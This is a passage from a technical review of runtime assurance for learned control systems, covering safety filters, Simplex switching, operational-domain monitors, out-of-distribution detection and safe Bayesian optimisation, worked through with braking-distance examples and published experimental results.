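| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No filter, violations penalised | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
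| Filter, interventions penalised | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Filter, executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

Agents trained behind a filter without a penalty docked almost as often with the filter off as with it on. But with it off, they broke a safety rule on 155 of the roughly 230 steps in an average run, so they had learned to dock while relying on the filter to enforce the speed limit. Adding a small penalty nearly eliminated these violations. Agents did far worse when training recorded the executed action. The filter intervened on practically every step when it was on, and when it was off, the average run ended after 18 steps, nearly all of them in violation.

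Agents did not always become dependent on the filter. With an implicit switch, unpenalised agents docked in 92% of two-dimensional runs with the filter and 34% without it. The penalty helped less here, as penalised agents' success still fell from 73% to 46%. In three dimensions, penalised agents did about equally well either way, at 89% and 92%. Even within one set-up, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random numbers used in training. A developer therefore can't infer independence from the training method and has to test the finished policy without its filter, presumably in simulation.

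Hamilton and colleagues concluded that penalising violations without any filter gave the most consistent results, and that penalising interventions was best when training itself had to be safe. They also found explicit Simplex more effective for training than barrier filters. They explain that Simplex switches only at the last moment, so the agent experiences more varied situations, whereas a barrier filter's gentle early corrections keep it away from the boundary. Barrier filters may therefore be less useful in training, even though their smoothness is attractive in service.

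### Building corrections into the controller

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, successfully learn from the executed action. After each round of training, they add the filter's past corrections to the controller, so the next round starts from the corrected behaviour. A new barrier filter then checks the result. Because storing every earlier controller would be impractical, a second neural network learns to reproduce the sum of the old corrections.

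The filter also allows for an inaccurate model. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate together with its uncertainty, learns the difference between the model and the real motion. The barrier condition then includes a margin of k standard deviations, with k = 2 for about 95% confidence. In simulation, the filter used a pendulum model whose mass and length were both 40% too high. The pendulum stayed within its permitted range of one radian either side of upright, while the same learning algorithms without the filter violated the limit severely. The filter held the pendulum at the edge of the range in the first round but made no corrections by the last.

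In a second test, the policy drove the fourth of five simulated cars in a line, and the filter enforced a minimum gap of 2 m. No run with the filter broke the limit. Without it, almost every run had collisions, even late in training. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good driving policy but stayed safe, which is good evidence that the safety came from the filter, not the learning.

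Cheng and colleagues assumed that they already had a valid safe set, and their filter can only keep the violation small where the actuators are too weak to satisfy the barrier condition. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies, they found differences in starting conditions and tuning that favoured the safe methods. Most of the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for these differences, which is a reason for caution about comparisons in this field.

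### Retraining after an intervention

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) keeps the switch and backup controller of the original Simplex design and adds a module that retrains the primary controller after an intervention. The primary controller keeps proposing commands while the backup is in control. The module simulates each proposal for one time step and heavily penalizes it if it would have led to a state from which the backup could not recover. The primary controller regains control once the state is far enough from the switching boundary, or once a simulation predicts no further switch in the near future.

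They first compared penalties with substitution on a pendulum. Policies trained by replacing unsafe commands with the backup's and learning from the replacements issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while policies trained with penalties for unsafe commands issued none. Both learning algorithms they tried gave the same result, which agrees with the poor results Hamilton and colleagues got from recording executed actions.

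The main experiment used a simulated rover crossing a field of 12 obstacles. After five million steps of initial training, the researchers ran it from 10,000 random starting points. The switch intervened in 456 runs, and the backup drove for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one retraining update. They then tested the primary controller alone from 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 before retraining to 8 afterwards, and the rover reached its target in 970 runs instead of 865. Another three million steps of ordinary training helped much less, probably because retraining concentrated on the places where the rover got into trouble.

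In another simulation, Phan and colleagues used an insulin pump controller they had deliberately undertrained. The controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards, but starting with such a poor controller makes a large improvement easier. The rover's obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, and Phan and colleagues say its controller coped well, but not perfectly, with new layouts. The experiments therefore show that a controller can learn from interventions in a familiar environment, but a widening step requires more than that.

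### Keeping the filter or removing it

Dependence on a filter is harmless if the filter is always present and always works. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy can ignore its filter completely during training and still end up performing as well as the best safe policy, provided the same filter remains in service. The filter turns every unsafe command into a safe one, so the policy cannot cause a violation even if it never stops proposing unsafe commands. The filter also passes every safe command unchanged, so the policy can still do anything a safe policy could.

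The theorem requires a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when a command would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. It also assumes that training starts inside that set, that the learning algorithm converges and that the environment doesn't change over time. In simulated tests, Oh and colleagues saw no violations during training, and filtered policies performed as well as or better than unfiltered ones. But a widening step changes the environment, so the theorem doesn't cover an old policy in a new domain until the policy has trained there.

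Later work has followed the advice to use the same filter in training and operation. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies trained this way learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) describes a similar system in which the policy's reward contains no safety term and a separate process trains the filter. Both rely on learned judgements of safety, so neither has the perfect filter in the theorem.

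*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes policies meant to control a machine with as few updates as possible. When researchers removed the safeguard's override and penalty from training, the average time between updates fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor. This suggests that a safeguard can improve performance as well as limit it. Because the researchers removed the override and the penalty together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

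Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, instead remove the filter after training. They argue that a humanoid robot has too little computing power and too noisy an estimate of its own state for a filter to run well on board. During simulated training they use both a barrier filter and a reward for respecting the barrier, so that the policy learns to propose safe commands itself. A Unitree G1 humanoid then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter. The demonstration is impressive, but the barrier function no longer guarantees anything once the filter is gone. The case for safety then depends on tests of the policy, which runtime assurance was meant to avoid.

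### Does a falling intervention rate justify widening?

A developer who wants to widen an envelope may point out that the filter now intervenes less often. In training, this can be a sign of progress. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily at first and less as training went on, while the car stayed on course for longer. The Neural Simplex rover is a clearer case because the switching rule, the obstacles and the starting points were the same before and after retraining, so the fall from 100 to 8 must have come from the controller.

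On public roads, conditions rarely stay the same. Suppose a fleet has ten interventions per 1,000 km on busy streets and one on quiet streets. If it drives half its distance on each, the overall rate is 5.5. If it later drives only a fifth of its distance on busy streets, the rate falls to 2.8, although the cars drive the same way as before.

The filter can also become less sensitive. In the braking example, with the obstacle 40 m away, raising α from 0.5 to 1 allows the car to accelerate where the filter previously made it brake at 1 m/s². The intervention disappears from the log even though the primary controller hasn't changed. The log may also fail to show an error in the filter's model. On the wet road of the previous section, the car can brake at only 2 m/s². A filter that still assumes 3 m/s² computes a margin of 16 m when the true margin is 4 m, so it brakes at 1 m/s², as on a dry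 road, when it should brake at about 1.7 m/s². If the sensors miss an obstacle, the filter doesn't intervene.

A controller can also reduce interventions by achieving less. In two-dimensional docking with an explicit switch, adding a penalty cut interventions for Hamilton and colleagues' SAC agents from 148 to 25 per run. Judged by that count alone, the penalised agents would have looked like an improvement, but the success rate also fell, from 3.8% to 0.1%. Their runs lasted an average of 994 steps out of a possible 1,000, so most had evidently run out of time. The researchers note that the rewards had been designed for PPO, which may explain the low success rates.

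A falling rate is therefore weak evidence unless the developer can rule out these other explanations. That requires reporting the rate separately for each set of conditions, alongside the number of completed trips. Replaying old recordings through the current filter would show whether it still catches what it used to catch, and feeding it bad commands on a test track would show whether it still corrects them. Testing the primary controller in simulation without the filter would show how much the controller depends on it. If the improvement remains after these checks, it supports a claim that the controller has become better in its present domain. It could reasonably support a small increase in speed on the same streets, but it provides little evidence about snow or a second city, where the controller may propose commands it never needed before.

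Improvements in the primary controller also make the filter harder to assess, because it has fewer occasions to intervene in service. A learned filter then has fewer new examples of danger to train on. *FAITH* addresses this shortage by keeping old records of unsafe and near-unsafe situations in the filter's training data. Those records come from the domain where the system already operates, so a filter for a wider domain still needs examples from the new conditions.

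## Detecting that conditions have left the approved domain

The proof behind a safety filter or switch holds only while its assumptions are true. On the wet road in the previous section, the car could no longer brake at the assumed 3 m/s². The filter checks the car's commands but not whether conditions still match its assumptions. A domain monitor measures the conditions around the system and raises an alarm when they no longer match those the approval assumed.

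A good domain monitor can also improve performance. If the monitor reliably recognises wet roads, the car in the braking example can drive at 51 km/h on dry roads and slow to 42 km/h only on wet ones.

### From a written domain to a response

An approval might permit driving "in light rain". A computer can't check that condition until engineers choose a quantity to represent it, a sensor to measure that quantity and a limit on its value. This step is easy to neglect. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, criticizes existing work for not directly expressing the domain in numbers.

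The measurements are also uncertain. Suppose the car estimates from wheel slip that it could brake at 3.2 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². The estimate meets the required 3 m/s², but a value two standard deviations lower, 2.6 m/s², does not. A cautious monitor uses the lower value and treats the road as wet.

The alarm has to come early enough for the system to respond before it leaves its approved domain. If the monitor averages its readings over 5 seconds to suppress noise, and pulling over takes another 15 seconds, a car at 51 km/h covers about 280 m before it stops. An alarm based only on the fog around the car would come 280 m too late, so the monitor needs a forecast, reports from cars ahead or a trend in its own readings. In *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans also wants the alarm to come before the system leaves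 its domain.

Finally, the system needs a response that suits the problem. On a wet road, slowing from 51 to 42 km/h restores the guarantee, and this takes only 1.2 seconds even with the weaker brakes. In light fog, not overtaking may be enough. If the system can't continue safely with such restrictions, it has to seek a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped or reduced state such as standing on the hard shoulder.

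### Writing rules from a hazard analysis

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) show how to choose the variables for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off area to a free space. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and work backwards through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could cause it. Detecting the pedestrian depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed, while braking depends on the road surface and speed.

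Each condition then gets a unit and numerical bounds. Rain counts as light below 0.25 cm per hour and heavy at 0.77 cm per hour or more. The worst of five fog grades applies when visibility is below 60 m. At run time, the monitor only has to compare readings with these limits, which is fast, and an assessor can read every rule.

But separate limits miss combinations of conditions. For example, fog that is harmless at 10 km/h may be dangerous at 40 km/h. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore refine the limits with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests learned from simulated runs. For one combination of lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, but another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h back inside it unless the rain is very heavy. As printed, the rules contradict each other at 60 km/h. An advantage of this method is that an engineer can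 find such a conflict by reading the rules.

The same researchers also feed the measured conditions into a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. The network computes a confidence score for the object detector. This score can fall gradually as conditions get worse instead of changing abruptly at a limit.

Rules can cover only the conditions somebody thought of. If the hazard analysis left out smoke, the car may have no limit for smoke and no sensor to measure it. It could then drive into smoke at midday, with no rain, and still pass every check. The unrecorded limit in the Transavia's flutter tests was a similar gap.

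### Learning a monitor from counterexamples

Engineers can instead use simulated failures to find the boundary. Torfah and colleagues developed a framework for this, and Cluitmans uses a variation of it. The engineers describe a range of scenes, including roads, traffic and weather, and the system drives through a sample of them in a simulator. Because the simulator has the true position of every object, it can label each moment by whether the system breaks a safety requirement within, say, the next five seconds. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts the label from quantities the real system can measure.

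Next, the engineers run new simulations to look for counterexamples, in which the monitor misses a failure or raises a false alarm. They add these runs to the training data, retrain the monitor and repeat the search until errors are rare enough. A longer warning period gives the system more time to respond but tends to produce more false alarms, because the early signs of trouble are usually less distinctive. Cluitmans uses decision trees as monitors because they are quick to train and easy to interpret.

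For the final check, about 18,400 independent simulations are enough to estimate the monitor's error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. Running that many is feasible, but the estimate applies only to scenes like those in the simulator. If simulated rain doesn't blur the camera image, even a million runs won't show how the monitor performs on blurred images.

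A further difficulty is that the monitor has only sensor readings, while the danger depends on the true situation. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses the example of an aircraft coming in to land while vehicles move on the ground. For a sequence of readings o, the monitor should raise an alarm when

Σₛ d(s) μ(o | s) r(s) > λ.

The sum runs over every possible true history s. Here d(s) is the probability of that history, μ(o | s) is the probability that it would produce the readings o, r(s) is its risk, and λ is the alarm threshold.

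Suppose a vehicle is on the runway in 5% of approaches, and the perception system misses it 10% of the time. Let the risk be 1 if a vehicle is there and 0 if not. For the reading "runway clear", the sum is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If fog raises the miss rate to 60%, the sum is 0.03. With λ = 0.01, a monitor that can also measure fog should raise an alarm in fog but not in clear air, even though the perception system gives the same reading in both.

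### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection compares the current input with the data used to train the network, so it doesn't need a list of conditions. One common method records the network's internal values for the training images and measures how far the values for a new image are from them. The network's confidence is a poor substitute because it can be very high even when the network is wrong.

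Engineers set the alarm threshold using familiar images that they kept out of training. A threshold that accepts 95% of these images wrongly rejects the other 5%. A camera that takes ten images a second would then produce a false rejection about every two seconds, so the monitor has to combine results from many images before it raises an alarm.

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct answer for each input, p(y | x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The machine itself can also cause the shift, for example when a worn camera mounting vibrates.

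Their review uses traffic signs to separate problems that require different remedies. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, so the car shouldn't be driving there. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it from the few examples in its training data. The developer needs more data, and the original approval may have rested on too little evidence. Poor training settings can also keep a network from learning a sign, and if the training data contain many examples of it, a detector that looks for unfamiliar images will probably raise no alarm.

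Unfamiliar input is also different from unsafe input. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, point out that an unfamiliar image of a stop sign may or may not invalidate a guarantee against collisions, because the car might recognise the sign anyway or already be braking for the car in front. Conversely, black ice can look just like the damp asphalt in thousands of training images, so the camera's monitor detects nothing unusual, although the car can no longer brake as the proof assumed.

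### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Black ice would be easier to detect by checking the assumption about braking directly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, an earlier position paper, propose a separate monitor for each assumption behind a safety proof. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline with sonar while avoiding obstacles. The researchers had verified a model of the vehicle, but the result depended on these assumptions:

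- The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers.
- It moves as the model predicts.
- Its errors in measuring the distance to an obstacle stay within a limit.
- Its errors in measuring its distance and direction from the pipeline also stay within limits.
- The obstacle detector doesn't miss obstacles.
- The detector doesn't report obstacles that aren't there.

A strong current can invalidate assumptions about how an underwater vehicle moves, and murky water can invalidate assumptions about its sonar. A monitor of the vehicle's movement can detect an unusual current even if nobody listed currents as a condition, because it measures the current's effect on the vehicle rather than the current itself.

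Some assumptions matter only part of the time, and leaving them out when they are irrelevant avoids needless alarms. Errors in the detector's distance measurements and false reports matter only when it currently reports an obstacle, while missed obstacles matter only when it reports none. (The paper's printed formula swaps missed and false obstacles, but the explanation beside it is clear.)

Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds. If two independent assumptions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, both hold with probability 0.72. The proof guarantees safety whenever all the relevant assumptions hold, so the probability that they all hold should be a lower bound on the probability of safety. The true probability of safety may be higher because the vehicle can stay safe even when an assumption fails.

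Ruchkin and colleagues tested the idea in 194 simulated runs in which the underwater vehicle had to turn sharply before it came too close to the pipeline. In each run, a fin had a 33% chance of sticking and limiting the turn. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle was in a state the proof covered, and another checked whether it moved as the model predicted. The monitors predicted whether the vehicle would stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds, the longest warning the test allowed. A second test used 2,002 runs of a simulated car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, where "safe" meant reaching the top within a time limit.

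Each number below is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen safe moment higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Monitor | Underwater vehicle | Hill-climbing car |
|---|---|---|
| State covered by the proof | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Movement matches the model | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Product of the two | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Combination learned from data (Bayesian) | 0.92 | 0.76 |

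These scores summarise performance across all possible thresholds, so they don't give a single detection rate or false-alarm rate. A lower threshold would detect more failures but raise more false alarms. Combining the monitors helped, but a score of 0.82 still means the product ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order.

When an assumption failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time and the car 18%. A broken assumption was therefore a strong sign of danger in these tests, partly because the researchers had chosen assumptions closely tied to safety. The monitors were sometimes overconfident, and at worst the product exceeded the true rate of safety by about 18 percentage points in both tests. A more cautious calibration corrected this for the underwater vehicle but not for the car. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision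 on whether a system is safe.

### Inferring the domain from data

All of these methods assume that somebody has described the domain, the failures or the assumptions in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each record becomes an anchor point xᵢ, and a function measures how close a new condition x is to it. With a single variable and a width σᵢ, the function is

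αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²).

The method then combines the values for all the anchor points:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − α_N(x)).

A condition belongs to the domain if α(x) is at least some threshold ζ. Suppose a car's anchors are records of driving in rain of 2 and 4 mm per hour, and the width is 1 mm per hour. At 3 mm per hour, each anchor contributes 0.61, and α(x) is 0.85. At 6 mm per hour, α(x) is 0.14. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore include 3 mm per hour and exclude 6.

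Engineers set the threshold ζ using valid records they have kept aside. They decide what share of valid conditions the monitor may wrongly exclude, say 5%, and choose ζ so that about 95% of the reserved records fall inside. If they also have examples of conditions outside the domain, the method narrows the functions near those examples until it excludes all of them.

This approach handles combinations of conditions well. If a fleet has driven fast on dry roads and slowly in heavy rain, separate limits on speed and rain would also allow fast driving in heavy rain, but the anchor points would exclude it. However, α measures closeness to past conditions, not safety. If a few cars got through dense fog safely by luck, their records would make dense fog part of the domain unless somebody marked it as outside. Adding new records can also enlarge the domain, so each update could widen it without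 anyone's approval.

Measuring how close a system is to the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) is harder for agents built on language models, which plan tasks from written instructions and carry them out with software tools or robots. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a five-part ODD for these agents, covering physical surroundings, sensing, context such as time and occupancy, rules about authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. A second set of limits applies within this domain and governs how much autonomy the agent has, which tools it may use and how long it may act before a checkpoint. If conditions leave the domain, the agent must restrict its plan, hand over to a person or seek a minimal risk condition. In their example, a care robot must skip a room where a clinical procedure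 is under way. Much of this carries over from vehicles, but distance from the boundary has no clear counterpart. A car can measure that visibility is 20 m above its limit and falling. Nobody has an adequate measure of how close two plans are in meaning, and changing one word of an instruction can preserve its meaning or reverse it, so it is unclear how a monitor could tell that an agent is nearing the edge of its permitted tasks.

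### How many alarms are true

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the event it detects is rare. Suppose 1 trip in 1,000 leaves the approved domain, and a monitor detects 99% of these exits but also raises an alarm on 1% of other trips. In 100,000 trips, it detects 99 of the 100 exits and raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 trips, so 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are true.

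The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% of trips for half the alarms to be true, and to about 0.011% for nine in ten to be true. These are rates per trip, but a monitor may check conditions every second, or 1,200 times on a 20-minute trip. If errors were independent across checks, even a 1% false-alarm rate per trip would allow only one false alarm in about 119,000 checks.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common exits are. In a winter month when 1 trip in 20 leaves the domain, 84% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. If rain causes most exits and the authority then approves driving in rain, exits might fall to 1 trip in 10,000. Only about 1% of alarms would then be true, although the monitor is as accurate as before. A developer therefore can't assume that the share of true alarms will stay the same when the domain widens.

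How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. Slowing down needlessly on 1% of trips is a minor nuisance, but stopping needlessly in a motorway lane is dangerous, so it makes sense to slow down on weak evidence and require stronger evidence before stopping. A second monitor can provide that evidence. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 91% of the alarms they both raise will be true, and both monitors will raise an alarm on 98% of exits. Two monitors that use the same camera are unlikely to make independent errors.

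### Checking what the learned perception missed

A domain monitor may correctly report normal conditions on a sunny day on an approved road while the car's neural network fails to detect a parked lorry. To address this problem, Perception Simplex applies the Simplex idea to perception, adding a simpler obstacle detector whose performance engineers can verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and extends it.

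The simpler detector uses geometry to find clusters of points in lidar measurements. It doesn't identify objects, but it guarantees to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m. The detector then guarantees to find an obstacle 0.5 m high from 40 m away, but one 0.3 m high only from 20 m. With the reaction time and braking rate of the earlier example, a car that must stop for the lower obstacle can drive at no more than about 34 km/h. Below the speed limit derived in this way, the car brakes to a stop if the geometric detector finds a critical obstacle that the network missed.

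This protects the car but makes it stop too often. The geometric detector has no information about lanes, so an obstacle beside the road can trigger a full stop. Synergistic Simplex lets the two layers exchange information. The safety layer can send the location of the missed obstacle to the learned planner, which may find a safe way around it. The safety layer checks the new plan and brakes if it isn't safe. The safety layer also uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for obstacles in the car's lane, only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

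Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that the layer may use those that neither feed into the learned obstacle detector nor depend on it, such as lane detection. This rules out earlier processing steps that feed the detector, because a single fault there could affect both the detector and the check on it.

A driving-simulator experiment tested the use of lane information, with ten runs for each design and each obstacle position. It imitated a missed obstacle by replaying commands that the network had issued on an empty road, this time with an obstacle present. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the network alone crashed every time, while both Simplex designs always stopped. With the obstacle in the next lane, no car crashed, and the network alone completed all ten runs, Synergistic Simplex seven, and Perception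 Simplex one. In a separate simulator, where the planner could respond to warnings about an obstacle in the car's lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

The improvement is large, but the tests were small and took place in clear daylight without traffic. No one has yet tested the two directions of communication together in one system.

The guarantee holds only when obstacle detection fails by itself. Bansal and colleagues rightly argue that wrong lane boundaries would make a car unsafe with either design, but by their calculation, Synergistic Simplex can be riskier than Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident half the time, an unprotected obstacle error does so 80% of the time, and a lane error misleads Synergistic Simplex's safety layer half the time. If both errors occur, the chance of an accident is 50% with Perception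 Simplex, 70% with Synergistic Simplex and 90% with neither. Glare or heavy rain could plausibly cause both errors at once.

Both designs also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. The assumption about obstacles may hold on a motorway with separated carriageways, but it fails on a street where pedestrians cross. A domain monitor for these designs would therefore have to check the type of road and the movement of traffic as well as the weather.

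## Learning methods that enlarge the safe set

Runtime assurance keeps a system inside a safe set, the states that engineers have already proven safe. Better data can enlarge this set. In the braking example, the set grows if tests support a higher guaranteed braking rate.

Collecting the data is itself risky, since the most useful measurements come from near the edge of the safe set. Most safe learning methods begin with a small region that engineers know to be safe and test a point near its edge. The result reduces the uncertainty about nearby points outside the region, and the method adds those it can now certify as safe. It then repeats the process at the new edge until no more points qualify. Flight testers expand an aircraft's envelope in a similar way, but in these methods a written rule limits how far each step may go.

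### Estimating the margin at untested speeds

Suppose engineers want to know a car's stopping margin, the distance left in front of an obstacle after an emergency stop, at speeds nobody has tested. A Gaussian process gives an estimate μ(v) for every speed v, together with a standard deviation σ(v). It assumes that similar speeds have similar margins. After one exact measurement y at speed v₁, a common version gives

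μ(v) = cy and σ(v) = s√(1 − c²), where c = exp(−(v − v₁)² / 2l²).

Here s describes how much margins vary overall, and l is the range of speeds over which they stay similar. The engineers choose both values or fit them to data.

Say the car stops with 6 m to spare at 14 m/s, and the engineers set s = 5 m and l = 2 m/s. At 15 m/s, the estimate is 5.3 m with a standard deviation of 2.35 m. At 16 m/s, it is 3.6 m with a standard deviation of 4 m, because that speed is further from the only measurement.

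A cautious method relies on a lower confidence bound, μ − βσ, instead of the estimate μ. With β = 2, the bound is 0.6 m at 15 m/s and −4.3 m at 16 m/s, so 15 m/s passes but 16 m/s needs more data. With β = 3, the bound at 15 m/s is −1.8 m and that speed fails too, so the result depends on the choice of β as well as the measurements.

### SafeOpt

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this procedure into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It searches for the setting x with the best performance f(x) and is designed never to test a setting whose performance falls below a threshold h. Engineers must supply at least one safe starting point and a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much f can change per unit of distance between settings.

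If ℓ(x) is the lower confidence bound at a point x that is already in the safe set, SafeOpt adds a new point x′ when

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two points.

Suppose the engineers have proven a margin of at least 6 m at 14 m/s and believe that it shrinks by at most 3 m for each added m/s. With h = 0, the rule certifies speeds up to 16 m/s, because 6 − 3 × 2 = 0. If the margin really shrinks by 6 m per m/s, only speeds up to 15 m/s are safe. The certificate for 16 m/s is then false, because the car would need 6 m more road than it has, and the engineers cannot detect the error from the calculation.

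Engineers can easily set L too low if they measure how quickly the margin shrinks with speed in slow tests and assume that the rate stays the same at higher speeds. In the braking example, the stopping distance is 0.5v + v²/(2a), so each added m/s uses up about 0.5 + v/a metres of margin. With a = 3 m/s², that is 3 m at 7.5 m/s but more than 5 m at 14 m/s.

In each round, SafeOpt updates its confidence intervals and applies the rule to find new safe points. It then tests the most uncertain point across two groups of certified points: those that might enlarge the safe set and those that might be the best setting.

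The steps usually get smaller as the set approaches its limit. Suppose the margin shrinks by 2 m for each additional m/s, and L = 3 is the assumed upper limit on that rate. A perfect measurement at 16 m/s shows a margin of 2 m and certifies speeds up to 16.67 m/s. The next measurement, at 16.67 m/s, certifies 16.89 m/s, and the sequence approaches the true limit of 17 m/s. If repeated tests can determine the margin only to within 0.5 m, the sequence stops at 16.75 m/s. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only a setting close to the best this process can reach, which may not be the best overall.

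SafeOpt provably finds such a setting after a limited number of tests and keeps every test along the way safe, with a total failure probability of at most δ. The proven limit on the number of tests grows with the size of the reachable set and increases at least fourfold when the permitted error is halved. The proof assumes that the starting points are safe, that L is correct, that measurement noise and the complexity of f have known limits, and that f doesn't change.

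In simulations, Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt on 100 random functions from 100 starting points each. It rarely tested an unsafe point, while a standard algorithm without the safety rule tested several. A simpler safe algorithm, which always chose the most promising point certified as safe, sometimes got stuck because it skipped poorly performing points near the edge of the safe set that would have enlarged the set if tested. A commercial fleet could have the same problem, because cars that drive normally to provide good service will collect little data near their limits.

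The researchers also tested SafeOpt on recorded data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting can be painful. SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set. Because the data had already been recorded, the experiment didn't test whether the algorithm could be trusted on a live animal or machine.

### How often the certificates are wrong

The original theory makes β very large. Sui and colleagues set

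β² = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ),

where B limits the complexity of f, t is the number of tests, and γ measures how much those tests could reveal about f. With ten tests, δ = 0.01 and γ = 1, β is more than 300. No useful region would qualify with a lower bound 300 standard deviations below the estimate. According to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, published implementations have instead used fixed values such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidate the proof.

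Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of this shortcut. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with β = 2 on a function whose Lipschitz constant they knew, and 2,862 runs tested at least one unsafe point. With a newer and tighter formula for β and the function's true complexity, none of the 10,000 runs did. When they set the complexity too low, 1,338 runs failed, although the formula was supposed to limit failures to about 100.

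Those results come from a single function. In a related experiment on 100 functions, the confidence band with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function in an average of 2,727 out of 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 between functions. Because the failure rate varied so much between functions, a team that had used β = 2 safely on one machine would have little reason to expect it to be safe on another.

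The newer formula is still hard to use in practice because engineers need to know the function's complexity before the first test. Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive an upper limit on that complexity from realistic knowledge of a machine. If engineers instead choose a very high value, the confidence intervals can become so wide that the safe set never grows.

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. If a test at x gives the measurement y, and measurement errors never exceed E, LoSBO adds x′ when

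y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The Gaussian process now only helps choose which safe point to test next, so a poor model can slow learning but can't cause an unsafe test. If L and E are correct, every test is certain to be safe, not just very likely to be. Fiedler and colleagues found that SafeOpt's proof that the search will succeed did not carry over to LoSBO, but LoSBO explored well in their experiments.

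The guarantee still depends on the Lipschitz constant L. Engineers can't safely measure L beforehand, because they would need L to know which measurements are safe, so they have to get it from physics or from similar machines. Physics gives a good limit for stopping distance but is much less help in determining how a pedestrian detector's error rate changes as rain gets heavier. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey of 18 algorithms, lists how to estimate an unknown Lipschitz constant as an open question.

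Some methods avoid L by certifying each point from its own lower confidence bound, as in the example with β = 2 above. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapts SafeOpt in this way and shows how the safe set grows after 1, 5 and 13 evaluations. Needing so few evaluations is attractive when each one risks an aircraft. But the method depends entirely on the confidence bounds, and Fiedler and colleagues list it among those that used β = 2.

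### Many variables, gaps and sudden changes

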